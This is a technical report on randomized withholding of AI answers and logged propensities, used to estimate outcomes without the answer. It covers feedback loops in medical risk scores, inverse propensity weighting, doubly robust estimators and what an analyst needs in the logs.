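# Separating an AI answer's influence from the world's own course by randomized withholding and logged probabilities

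## Why outcomes recorded after an AI answer mislead the next model

Developers build most predictive AI systems from records of past cases and periodically refit them on newer ones. Once people act on a system's answers, those answers affect the outcomes in the newer records. A doctor may read a risk score and prescribe a drug, or a buyer may read a demand forecast and change an order, and the outcome recorded later is partly a result of the answer. An answer here is any output of an AI system that a person may act on, such as a score, a forecast or a text. Statisticians have several ways to separate an answer's influence from what would have happened anyway. The best understood methods withhold or vary some answers at random and log the probability of each choice. Many of the worked examples come from medicine, where doctors already use risk scores routinely.

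One such score is ASPRE, which estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a disorder of high blood pressure that endangers both mother and fetus. Aspirin through the second and third trimesters lowers this risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors do not give it to everyone. ASPRE uses ultrasound scans and other measurements from early pregnancy to help them decide who should take aspirin. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023) use ASPRE as their running example in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. They expect it to need periodic updating because the population of mothers changes, and the risk factors change with it.

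Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that simply refitting the score to newer records could dangerously underestimate the risk, because doctors will have treated the mothers whom the old score flagged. In an invented and deliberately exaggerated example, a group of mothers would face a 60% risk under ordinary care. Their score is high, so their doctors prescribe aspirin, and only 2% fall ill. An analyst then refits the score to the latest data, which pair measurements from early pregnancy with eventual diagnoses. Because 2% of mothers with these measurements fell ill, their new score is 2%. The arithmetic is correct, but the new score harms the group that gained most from the original one. When next year's mothers arrive with the same measurements, their doctors see a score of 2% and prescribe nothing, and the risk goes back to 60%, or higher if it has drifted upward in the meantime.

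From here on, naive retraining means refitting a model on outcomes that its own answers have affected, while treating those outcomes as unaffected. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) call this practice naive updating in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*.

### What happens when the retraining repeats

If the analyst keeps refitting in the same way, the 60% outcome that followed the 2% score restores the high score, aspirin is given again, and the next refit drops the score back to 2%. Liley and colleagues prove a general version. If a higher score always leads to a larger intervention, each refitted score is a decreasing function *h* of the previous one, and *h* has exactly one fixed point, a score that it returns unchanged. If the slope of *h* at that point is −1 or steeper, successive scores end up alternating between two values. If the slope is gentler,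 they converge on the fixed point, where the score correctly predicts the outcome that follows when it is used.

Convergence can leave patients undertreated. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, and whose doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score might settle at 30%. The doctors then treat the patient more mildly than a 50% risk would call for, and the true risk under that milder treatment is indeed 30%.

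An attentive analyst would notice a fall from 60% to 2%, but could not tell from these data alone whether the population had become safer or the treatment had worked. Scores are updated because populations drift, and naive retraining, as Liley and colleagues put it, treats all of the change as drift. Records of who took aspirin would help, but hospitals do not always record interventions. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that it is also not enough to refit on the mothers who received a score and went untreated. Their doctors presumably had reasons for not treating them, and those reasons may be related to the risk.

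The error can also go in the opposite direction, with the next model overstating the risk of death. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model puts survival at 9% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. These patients get no ECMO and die, and the retrained model puts their survival at 0%. This error persists rather than oscillating, because the hospital never again gives ECMO to the patients whose survival could reveal it.

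Monitoring the model's accuracy is a poor safeguard. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy only to patients with long predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy withdraws treatment from the people it would have helped. Their survival worsens, the gap between the two groups widens, and the model separates long from short survivors at least as well as before.

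It is less clear how large the damage is in real hospitals. Vaid and colleagues simulated it with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. According to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023), a mortality model lost 9 to 39 percent specificity (the share of survivors it correctly predicts will survive) after retraining. The range is wide, and a simulation's results depend on how strongly its designers assume doctors respond to the model.

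### Two risks under one name

Let *X* be the context, meaning all the information the system has about a case, such as a mother's measurements or the text of a question. Let *A* be the system's answer, and let *Y* be the outcome recorded later, with *Y* = 1 if the mother develops pre-eclampsia and 0 if she does not. The withholding indicator *W* is 1 if the answer is withheld and 0 if it is delivered.

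Every case has two potential outcomes. *Y*(no answer) is what would happen if the answer did not reach the asker, and *Y*(answer) is what would happen if the system delivered it. Only one of them ever comes to light:

*Y* = *W* × *Y*(no answer) + (1 − *W*) × *Y*(answer)

The other stays unknown for good, and any method for measuring an answer's influence has to fill that gap with information from other cases. Averaging each potential outcome over all cases with the same context *x* gives two functions, where E stands for the expected value:

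*f*(*x*) = E[*Y*(no answer) | *X* = *x*]

*g*(*x*) = E[*Y*(answer) | *X* = *x*]

A doctor deciding whether to do something extra for a patient wants *f*, the risk if things take their usual course. When every case gets an answer, naive retraining estimates *g* instead, and doctors read the result as *f*. For the mothers in the illustration, *f* is 60% and *g* is 2%.

*f* includes the effects of ordinary care, so it is not the risk without treatment. A mother with no ASPRE score still has a doctor, who may prescribe aspirin on other grounds. The function *g* is specific to one system and the way people respond to it, so a new score or a new treatment guideline changes *g*.

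A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the outcomes and is useless for decisions. In this report's notation, one set of predictions can match both *f* and *g* only where the two are equal. The proof covers a simple setting (a single yes-or-no feature, and a past policy of treating everyone or no one), but the intuition seems to apply more widely.

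### Why non-users are a poor comparison

Consultation, meaning that the asker reads or uses the answer, is usually voluntary, so there will be many people who could have used the system and did not. Estimates of *f* based on these people can be confounded, because whatever led others to consult the system may also affect their outcomes.

A hypothetical hospital offers 1,000 patients a chatbot whose advice has no effect. Half the patients are in severe pain and half in mild pain, but the hospital does not record which. Of the patients in severe pain, 80% consult the chatbot, compared with 20% of those in mild pain. Doctors admit 40% of the severe cases and 5% of the mild ones. The 500 patients who consulted the chatbot include 400 severe and 100 mild cases, and 165 of them (33%) are admitted. The other 500 include 100 severe and 400 mild cases, and 60 of them (12%) are admitted. The chatbot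 appears to have nearly tripled the admission rate, but the difference arises only because more of the patients who consulted it were in severe pain.

If the hospital had recorded pain, it could have compared severe cases with severe cases and mild with mild, and the difference would have disappeared. But people often consult an AI for reasons that no database records. In the hospital trial behind *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients used a chatbot before only 998 (17.1%) of the 5,828 visits for which they had access to it. The recorded data showed that users were younger than non-users and more often male, employed and new to the hospital, but the two groups may also have differed in ways that were not recorded.

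A trial outside AI shows how badly such comparisons can mislead. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) reports on a wellness programme offered to 3,300 randomly chosen university employees and withheld from 1,534 others. In the year before the programme began, employees who later took part spent $1,384 less on medical care than those who did not. Comparing participants with non-participants reproduced the savings reported in earlier observational studies, and the bias remained after extensive statistical adjustment for other characteristics. Comparing the two randomized groups showed no significant effect on spending. The health policy blog The Incidental Economist reports the same pattern for employees leaving their jobs. Among non-participants, 15.4% left, against 7.2% of participants, but the gap between the randomized groups was much smaller, with 12%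 of the control group leaving against 10.8% of the group offered the programme.

### What a coin flip does

Suppose the hospital instead flips a coin for each of the 1,000 patients before anyone consults the chatbot, and offers it only to those who get heads. Because pain doesn't affect the coin, each group will have about 250 severe and 250 mild cases. Doctors will admit about 22.5% of each group, and the hospital will correctly conclude that the chatbot had no effect, without having to measure pain or even think of it. The hospital has to compare all patients offered the chatbot, including those who ignored it, with all patients denied it, because counting only those who consulted it would bring back the confounding.

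In the notation above, the coin justifies the second step of this line:

E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, *W* = 1] = E[*Y*(no answer) | *X* = *x*, *W* = 1] = *f*(*x*)

The first equality holds by definition, since the outcome of a withheld case is its no-answer outcome. The second requires withheld cases with context *x* to be the same, on average, as all other cases with that context. Using a coin flip to choose the withheld cases guarantees this, unlike self-selection.

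The argument rests on three assumptions. The first is known propensities. Whoever runs the system sets and records the probability of withholding, *e*(*x*) = P(*W* = 1 | *X* = *x*), in advance, and no nurse overrides the random assignment for a patient who looks unwell. If the probability differs between kinds of case, weighting must restore the balance. The second assumption is overlap, which means that *e*(*x*) is above zero for every kind of case one wants to learn about. A hospital that never withholds the score from its highest-risk mothers will learn nothing directly about *f* for them. The third is no interference, which means that one person's outcome does not depend on whether other people received answers.

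### Three questions that sound alike

Even when all three assumptions hold, the coin flip shows only what happens to a given asker who gets no answer while the system goes on serving everyone else.

Withholding an answer from one person can have a different effect from withholding it from everyone. Balcarcel and colleagues borrow an example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in which a published forecast that oil will rise by $20 within a week sets off a rush of buying that pushes the price past the forecast. Withholding the forecast from one randomly chosen trader shows how that trader fares without it. But the trader still faces the price that everyone else's buying produced, so the experiment doesn't show what oil would have cost had no one seen the forecast. The two effects are the same if there is no interference, meaning that the answer one person gets doesn't affect anyone else's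 outcome. Using the experiment to estimate what would happen if nobody got answers therefore depends on whether that assumption is believable.

A third question is what would have happened had the system never existed. People who have worked with a system for years may have changed their habits, and switching it off for a day does not change them back. The evidence on this is mixed. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI assistance. The doctors found adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI tools arrived at their centres and in 22.4% in the three months after. If the tools caused that fall, a holdout group today would understate how well the doctors would be doing had they never had the tools. But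 the study compared different patients before and after the tools arrived, and adjustment may not have fully removed the differences between the two groups.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial did not randomize the order of the phases either, and it counted polyps rather than adenomas. It therefore does not refute the Polish result, but it makes a large and general loss of skill look less likely.

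### Four positions

Researchers have proposed four responses to the problem. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend withholding answers from a randomly chosen holdout group and fitting the next model to those cases. A second approach is to give everyone an answer but vary it slightly at random, and to measure the influence by how far outcomes move with the variation. A third uses no deliberate randomization and models the influence from ordinary records of what people were told, what they did and what followed. The fourth drops *f* as the target and aims to predict what happens when the answers are given, which Perdomo and colleagues described in 2020 as performative prediction.

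## How weighting recovers the outcome without the answer

The simplest way to choose which answers to withhold is to flip a fair coin, but few hospitals would accept that. If an answer helps high-risk patients most, a responsible designer will withhold it from them less often than from others. The withheld cases then include too few high-risk patients to represent all patients. Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) corrects the imbalance by counting each withheld case several times. The number of times, called the weight, is one over the case's propensity, which here is the probability of withholding the answer.

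### A survey of no-answer outcomes

IPW comes from survey sampling. Suppose a statistician wants to know the total income of a district, and visits a random 1 in 5 of the households in town but only 1 in 20 of the remote farms. Scaling up the whole sample by one factor would undercount the farms. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed dividing each sampled unit's value *y* by the probability *π* of sampling it, and adding up the results:

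total ≈ sum over sampled units of *y* / *π*

A sampled farm counts 20 times, for itself and for 19 farms that the statistician never visited. A household in town counts 5 times.

A system that withholds answers at random is running a survey of this kind. The withheld cases are the sample, and each case's probability of entering it is its withholding probability *e*(*X*). Dividing Horvitz and Thompson's total by the number of cases, *n*, gives an estimate of the average no-answer outcome, θ = E[*Y*(no answer)]:

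IPW estimate = (1/*n*) × sum over all cases of *W* × *Y* / *e*(*X*)

Delivered cases have *W* = 0 and add nothing to the sum, though they still count towards *n*.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the random draw is exactly θ. The proof takes two lines:

E[*W* × *Y* / *e*(*X*) | *X*] = P(*W* = 1 | *X*) × E[*Y*(no answer) | *X*] / *e*(*X*) = *f*(*X*)

E[*W* × *Y* / *e*(*X*)] = E[*f*(*X*)] = θ

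The first line relies on random withholding, as the coin-flip argument did, and on overlap, which means the propensity we divide by is never zero. No step requires a model of what causes the outcome.

Being right on average does not make any single estimate precise. The variance is

(1/*n*) × (E[*Y*(no answer)² / *e*(*X*)] − θ²)

When the outcome is 0 or 1, the expectation inside the brackets simplifies to E[*f*(*X*) / *e*(*X*)]. It is large when the system rarely withholds answers from cases where events are common.

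### A worked example

In an invented example, people ask an AI system 10,000 questions, and the study records whether each asker is admitted to hospital within a month. The designer can tell the 2,000 high-risk questions from the 8,000 low-risk ones. An answer cuts the admission rate of high-risk askers from 60% to 10% and makes no difference to low-risk askers, so the designer withholds answers to only 5% of the high-risk questions but 20% of the low-risk ones. The counts below are averages over many draws.

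| | High-risk | Low-risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Event rate without the answer | 60% | 5% | 16% |
| Event rate with the answer | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| Probability of withholding | 5% | 20% | |
| Withheld answers | 100 | 1,600 | 1,700 |
| Events among withheld cases | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Weight | 20 | 5 | |
| Weighted events | 1,200 | 400 | 1,600 |

The true no-answer rate is 16%. Averaging all 10,000 records gives 6.5%, because most high-risk askers received an answer that helped them. Averaging only the 1,700 withheld cases gives 8.2%, about half the true rate, because high-risk questions make up only 6% of the withheld cases but 20% of all questions. Weighting the withheld cases gives 1,600 events in 10,000 questions, or 16%.

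The standard error of this estimate is about 1.6 percentage points, so a single run would usually give an estimate between 13% and 19%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 100 or so withheld high-risk cases. One more admission among them raises the estimate by 0.2 points, four times as much as one more among the low-risk cases.

On purely statistical grounds, the designer chose poor propensities. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which probabilities minimize the error of IPW. Equal probabilities are safest when the designer knows nothing about the outcomes or the rule to be evaluated, but when the designer knows both, the best probabilities rise with the square root of the event rate. With a fixed budget of 1,700 withheld answers, a square-root rule would withhold 39% of the high-risk answers and 11% of the low-risk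 ones, halving the standard error to 0.8 points. But it would also withhold the answer from about 790 high-risk askers instead of 100, leading to roughly 345 more admissions. Designers can choose probabilities for accuracy more freely when recommending songs or podcasts, where a bad suggestion does little harm. In one of Douglas and colleagues' simulations, with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from a well-chosen rule gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from uniform randomization.

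### Accepting some bias for less variance

Analysts often modify the weights to make the estimate more stable. The mildest change is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*:

self-normalized estimate = sum of *W* × *Y* / *e*(*X*), divided by sum of *W* / *e*(*X*)

With correct propensities, the weights average 1 over all *n* cases, counting zero for each delivered case, so the two denominators agree in the long run but differ in any one sample. If chance puts 115 high-risk questions into the holdout instead of 100, plain IPW counts too many people and too many events, and the estimate rises. Self-normalizing cancels much of this error. In the example, it lowers the standard error from 1.6 to 1.4 points, and it also keeps the estimated rate from exceeding 100%. It introduces a small bias, which shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate, because the average of a ratio generally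 differs from the ratio of the averages.

The error in a weighted estimate can shrink very slowly when some weights are enormous. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) published records of 103 million banner ads from the advertising company Criteo, which had filled each banner with one to six products at random and logged the probabilities. They used the records to evaluate a rule that fills banners uniformly at random. The weights should have averaged 1, but they averaged 0.98 for banners with one product and 0.93 for banners with two. The missing weight belonged to banners that Criteo's system showed so rarely that few or none turned up in the sample. With three or more products, the calculated confidence intervals became unreliable, and the researchers confined their benchmark to one-product banners. The problem is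 much worse for text answers, which consist of hundreds of successive word choices.

*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) uses a cruder remedy called clipping, which replaces every weight above a limit *M* with *M*. If the analyst of the 10,000 questions sets *M* at 10, each withheld high-risk case counts for 10 instead of 20. The standard error falls to 0.9 points, but the estimate now centres on 10%, which is six points too low, so an ordinary confidence interval would almost always exclude the true value. When events are coded 0 or 1, clipping can only lower the estimate, and the effect is largest for cases where the system was least likely to withhold its answer.

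In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013) clip by dropping the cases whose weights exceed the limit, then calculate how much those cases could have changed the estimate. In the example, dropping the high-risk cases leaves an estimate of 4%. The remaining weights average 0.8, so the estimate leaves out 20% of the population. The event rate among those people must lie between 0% and 100%, so θ must lie between 4% and 24%, give or take sampling error. Bottou and colleagues separate sampling error from the uncertainty caused by dropping cases because the remedies differ. More data of the same kind reduces sampling error, but only changing the propensities can narrow the 4–24% range.

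### Adding a model of the outcome

IPW makes no use of the analyst's knowledge about which cases are likely to have events. A doubly robust estimator adds it. The analyst starts with a model *m*(*X*) that predicts the no-answer outcome, averages its predictions over all cases, and then uses the withheld cases to correct its errors:

doubly robust estimate = (1/*n*) × sum over all cases of [*m*(*X*) + *W* × (*Y* − *m*(*X*)) / *e*(*X*)]

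This method can work even with a bad model. Suppose the analyst takes *m* from naive retraining on all 10,000 records, which predicts 12.5% for high-risk questions and 5% for low-risk ones, for an average of 6.5%. Among the 100 withheld high-risk cases, the model predicts 12.5 events, but 60 occur. Weighting the difference of 47.5 events by 20 adds 950 events, or 9.5 percentage points. The estimate is therefore 6.5% + 9.5% = 16%.

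Survey statisticians proposed estimators of this type in the 1970s, and James Robins and colleagues developed them for incomplete data in the 1990s. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) applied them to contextual bandits, which are decision problems in which a system repeatedly sees a context, chooses one of several actions and learns only that action's result. For example, a website that picks one news story for each visitor never learns whether the visitor would have clicked on another. Much of the software and theory for logged probabilities comes from research on contextual bandits.

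Withholding fits the definition with two actions, deliver and withhold. The logging policy is the rule that chose between them when the system collected the data. Off-policy estimation uses such data to estimate what a different rule would have led to. Each record gets an importance weight, which is the probability of its action under the different rule divided by the probability of that action under the logging policy. If the different rule is never to answer, the importance weight is 1/*e*(*X*) for withheld cases and 0 for delivered ones, the same weights as in IPW.

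When the logged propensities are correct, the doubly robust estimate is unbiased whatever the model predicts. For any *m*, its expected value at a given *X* is *m*(*X*) + (*f*(*X*) − *m*(*X*)), which is *f*(*X*). The choice of model affects only the variance, which follows from a theorem in the longer treatment by Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*:

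(1/*n*) × (Var[*f*(*X*)] + E[*σ*²(*X*) / *e*(*X*)] + E[(1 − *e*(*X*)) / *e*(*X*) × (*m*(*X*) − *f*(*X*))²])

Here *σ*²(*X*) is the variance of the no-answer outcome among cases with the same context. In the example, the first two terms are 0.05 and 1.15, and no model can reduce them. The last term is 1.38 with no model (*m* = 0, which is plain IPW), 0.86 with the naive model and 0 with a correct one. The standard errors are 1.6, 1.4 and 1.1 points, respectively. A bad enough model is worse than none. If *m* predicted an admission after every low-risk question, the standard error would rise to 2.0 points, even if its predictions for the high-risk questions were perfect.

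The protection against bias that gives the method its name matters when the logs are wrong. Suppose the log records a propensity *ê*(*X*) while the system in fact used *e*(*X*). Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is then

E[(1 − *e*(*X*) / *ê*(*X*)) × (*m*(*X*) − *f*(*X*))]

The doubly robust estimate has no bias if either the log or the outcome model is correct. If both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, which is smaller than either error. Suppose the log gives a 10% withholding probability for high-risk questions, but the system really withheld 5%. Plain IPW then gives the withheld high-risk questions a weight of 10 instead of 20 and estimates an overall rate of 10%, when the true rate is 16%. An outcome model that predicts 50% for high-risk questions, where the truth is 60%, gives an overall estimate of 14% on its own. The doubly robust estimate,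 which uses the same wrong log and wrong model, is 15%.

This protection does not cover unrecorded differences between patients, though the word "robust" may suggest that it does. If a nurse overrides the draw for patients who look unwell, and nobody records how they looked, the withheld cases are healthier than the others with the same *X*. A model fitted to the withheld cases has the same error, and the correction cannot remove it.

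Experiments broadly support the theory. Dudík and colleagues took nine public classification datasets, hid the result of every action except one chosen at random, and repeated this 500 times. The outcome model alone had a large bias, while IPW and the doubly robust estimator had none. Of those two, the doubly robust estimator had the smaller overall error. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation* (2026) reports a median relative error of about 2.1% for estimators that use an outcome model and 3.6% for those that only weight. These errors rose to 2.4% and 4.2% when a different scoring rule had produced the logs. The first group includes pure outcome models as well as doubly robust estimators, so the comparison shows the value of a good outcome model more than the value of combining one with weighting.

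### Weights in the training of a new model

A hospital that wants to update its risk score needs a new estimate of *f*(*x*) for each kind of patient, not just the average. Weights can enter here through the training loss, the measure of error that the fitting procedure minimizes. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, set out the method for predicting the risk of heart disease in people who do not take statins, from records in which some people started taking them. For withheld answers, the procedure looks for the model *m* that minimizes

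(1/*n*) × sum over all cases of [*W* / *e*(*X*)] × loss(*Y*, *m*(*Z*))

where *Z* is the information that the new model will have when doctors use it. *Z* may be less than *X*. A hospital might set its withholding probabilities with the help of a laboratory test that many clinics using the score will not have.

The weights are often unnecessary. If *Z* includes everything the propensity depends on, and the model is flexible enough to fit every kind of case, the analyst can fit it to the withheld cases without weights. Within a risk group everyone has the same chance of landing in the holdout, so an unweighted model that includes the risk group will correctly estimate 60% and 5%. Weights would only add noise. They also make no difference when the propensity is the same for everyone.

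Weights matter when the new model lacks a variable that affected the withholding. A model that lacks the risk group must give every question the same prediction, which is 8.2% without weights and 16% with them. Weights also matter when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. They then determine whether the line fits best for the population or for the people whose answers the system withheld most often.

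Testing a model usually requires weights even when training does not, because a test averages errors over the whole population. In the example, the naive score predicts 12.5% for high-risk questions and the correct one predicts 60%, while both predict 5% for low-risk questions. On all 10,000 records, the naive score has the lower mean squared error, 0.060 against 0.105, so an ordinary validation would select it. Weighting the withheld cases reverses the ranking, giving the naive score an error of 0.131 against 0.086 for the correct one. Boyer and colleagues show that such a weighted test is valid even if the model under test is badly wrong, and they give a doubly robust version. Their application estimates the propensities from patient records, so it depends on having measured every reason people started statins. A hospital that withheld answers at random would not need that assumption.

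Training a system to choose better answers is harder than training it to predict, because the importance weights depend on the rule being trained. Training can therefore lower the estimated loss by changing the weights without improving the answers. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that if all losses are positive, a rule that avoids every action in the log gets a weight of zero on every record, and so a perfect estimated loss of zero. They rescale the losses to prevent this. They also penalize rules whose estimated loss has a high variance, which discourages choosing rules that can hardly be tested with the logged data.

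### How the practice grew up

Search advertising was an early test of this method because search engines make millions of similar decisions a day. Bottou and colleagues worked with the system that places ads on Microsoft's search engine Bing. An ad had to reach a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results instead of at the side. For five weeks, the system multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number, which averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. Bottou and colleagues reweighted the records of 22 million pages to estimate what would have happened under reserves that Bing had not adopted.

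The estimates closely matched the numbers of ads, clicks and dollars per page measured on a separate share of the traffic, which ran with reserves about 18% lower. Compared with a third share that ran without randomization, the randomized pages carried slightly more ads above the results, but the differences in clicks and revenue were not statistically significant. The same records could also be used to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the experiment began, such as what would happen if the reserves depended on the search query. However, the uncertainty grew sharply for reserves outside the range that the random multipliers had covered.

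Microsoft researchers later turned the method into a general product. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, which chose actions partly at random, logged the probabilities, joined each decision to its outcome and continually retrained the model. On the MSN homepage, it picked a news story at random 33% of the time and followed the current model otherwise. Even so, clicks on one part of the page rose by more than 25% over the editors' own ordering in a two-week test. According to Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the pilot became a commercial service called Personalizer. Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer deployments in September 2023, and its *Personalizer frequently asked questions* gives the retirement date as 1 October 2026. The design is still a good guide to keeping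 logs that an analyst can use.

### What the log must contain

Agarwal and colleagues insist that the system record the context, the action and its probability when it decides, under a key that later links them to the outcome. A system that withholds answers must record slightly more.

| Entry | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Context, as the system saw it | Databases change, and a later copy may differ |
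| Eligibility for withholding | Exempt cases have a propensity of zero |
| Probability actually used, and the result of the draw | They determine the weight |
| The answer, even if withheld | It shows what the asker missed |
| Whether the asker read it | Delivery is not the same as consultation |
| The outcome, or a mark that it is missing | A blank could mean no event or no data |

It is easy to forget to record which cases were eligible for withholding. A designer may exempt emergencies, for instance, so that they always get an answer. Without an eligibility flag, the analyst will mistake exempt cases for eligible ones that were randomly assigned an answer and count them in *n*, which pulls the estimate down. With the flag, the analyst can exclude them and state that the result covers only eligible cases.

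The system should compute and store the answer even when it withholds it. A forecast that nobody saw cannot have influenced the outcome, so the withheld forecasts are the cleanest test of the system's accuracy. The stored answers also let an analyst estimate the effect of a particular answer, such as advice to see a doctor today, by comparing people who received it with people who would have received it had it not been withheld. Generating the answers afterwards is worse because the model may have changed.

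The record of who read the answer helps interpret the result, but using it to select cases would bring back the confounding. If offering the answer lowers the admission rate by 2 percentage points, and 20% of the people offered it read it, the average reduction among readers is 10 percentage points, assuming an unread answer has no effect.

The designer may change the withholding probability from month to month. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) proves that IPW stays unbiased on pooled records from several logging policies if each policy has overlap and each record includes its own propensity.

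### How logs fail

Many organizations don't record the propensities and reconstruct them later from the system's intended settings, which may not match what happened. On the MSN homepage, editors sometimes locked a story in place, and a typical log would then pair the editors' choice with the probability of the algorithm's choice. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this error by overriding 10% of the decisions in a day's training data. The estimated performance of the resulting model was off by a factor of 3, while with correct logs the discrepancy stayed within 5%. Accidentally including the chosen action among the model's inputs put the estimate off by a factor of 8.7.

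Lefortier and colleagues recommend checking whether the weights average 1. In the example they do, since 100 cases with a weight of 20 and 1,600 with a weight of 5 add up to 10,000, the total number of questions. If the log gives 10% for the high-risk questions instead of the true 5%, the average drops to 0.9. Chance alone would seldom move it by more than 0.05, so the analyst has good reason to suspect the log.

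Weighting also fails when a filter decides some cases with certainty. Suppose a safety rule always delivers the answer to high-risk askers. Their withholding propensity is then zero, the holdout contains none of them, and plain IPW returns 4%. Self-normalizing returns 5%, the rate among low-risk askers. Bottou and colleagues warn against self-normalizing for this reason, and *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) notes that without overlap the bias no longer disappears as data accumulate. A doubly robust estimate relies on the outcome model for high-risk askers, with no withheld cases to correct it. The average weight of 0.8 does reveal the gap, but without further assumptions the data can only place the outcome rate between 4% and 24%.

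Missing outcomes are more dangerous because the average weight does not reveal them. The Decision Service waited a fixed time for each outcome, 10 minutes on MSN, and entered a default such as zero if none arrived. The wait was fixed because clicks arrive sooner on some stories than on others, and a system that learned from each click as it came in would favour the stories with faster clicks. A default of zero makes sense for clicks but much less sense for hospital admissions, since a patient may have gone to another hospital. If a third of the admissions among withheld high-risk cases are missed and logged as zeros, the estimate drops from 16% to 12% while the weights still average 1.

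A second weight corrects for missing outcomes if the analyst knows how likely each outcome was to enter the log. Criteo kept only a random 10% of the ads that nobody clicked on, so Lefortier and colleagues counted each unclicked ad in the log ten times. Hospitals rarely know how likely an outcome was to be recorded. People who never received a warning may also attend fewer follow-up appointments, so withholding the warning may itself affect which outcomes go missing.

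Recent research suggests that poor logs are still common in the industry that developed these methods. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) notes that in real-time ad auctions the highest bidder wins with certainty, so every losing ad has a propensity of zero and standard weighting cannot evaluate it. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) addresses ranking systems with no randomness, and relies instead on the natural randomness in users' clicks. That may work for search results, where users choose among several items, but it is hard to see an equivalent for a patient who receives a single risk score.

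Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, report from Meta that multi-stage advertising systems typically do not log propensities, which are often not well defined. Auctions, filters and business rules alter the ranking model's choice before a user sees anything. Malmir and colleagues therefore train a classifier to distinguish logged ads from those a candidate system would have shown, and convert its probabilities into estimated importance weights. They clip these weights and use them to train an outcome model. On Meta's production traffic, the weighted model picked the best candidate more often than an unweighted one did, and adding a doubly robust correction gave the best results.

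Estimated weights cannot replace random variation that never happened. Malmir and colleagues prove that part of the error comes from ads that the old system rarely or never showed, and that this part remains however much data Meta collects. When a candidate system would show many such ads, they recommend running a live randomized test instead of using the logs.

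## The case for withholding answers from a random group

Liley and colleagues described the damage that naive retraining does and discussed three remedies: more complex modelling, controlled interventions, and a holdout group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues developed the holdout into a full procedure for updating medical risk scores. They argue that hospitals have an ethical duty at least to consider a holdout, because every realistic alternative they examined gives the whole population a worse score.

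The procedure runs in periods of, say, a year. Most patients get the current score, but towards the end of the year the hospital withholds it from a random group, whose doctors follow best practice without it. Analysts fit a new score to this group alone, and the hospital uses that score the following year. Withholding late in the year keeps the data recent, but the hospital would have to start earlier for a condition like pre-eclampsia, which doctors diagnose months after the first scan.

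### What the holdout competes with

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare the holdout with three other strategies and an idealized benchmark.

| Strategy | Data behind each new score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Patients whose score the hospital withheld at random | Those patients lose the benefit of the score |
| No update | None, as the original score stays in use | The score goes out of date |
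| Naive update | Patients who received the old score | The new score estimates *g*, and doctors read it as *f* |
| Any other method with a lasting bias | Anything | The bias affects everyone who gets a score |
| Benchmark | No-answer outcomes, observed without withholding anything | Impossible in practice |

They judge a strategy by how many adverse events it fails to prevent that a perfect score, equal to *f*, would have prevented. They mainly assume that the true risk drifts gradually but by a meaningful amount, that a score's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of cases it is based on, and that the harm from a wrong score is proportional to its squared error. They also assume that going without a score does a finite amount of harm.

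Under these assumptions, the costs of not updating and of naive updating grow at least in proportion to the number of patients, *N*. The holdout strategy's cost can grow as slowly as *N* to the power 2/3 if the hospital also updates more often as *N* rises. At that rate, eight times as many patients quadruple the cost. On a fixed schedule, even the benchmark's cost grows in proportion to *N*, because any score becomes less accurate between updates. The holdout strategy's cost then approaches the benchmark's, while the other strategies still have higher costs, provided updates are frequent enough.

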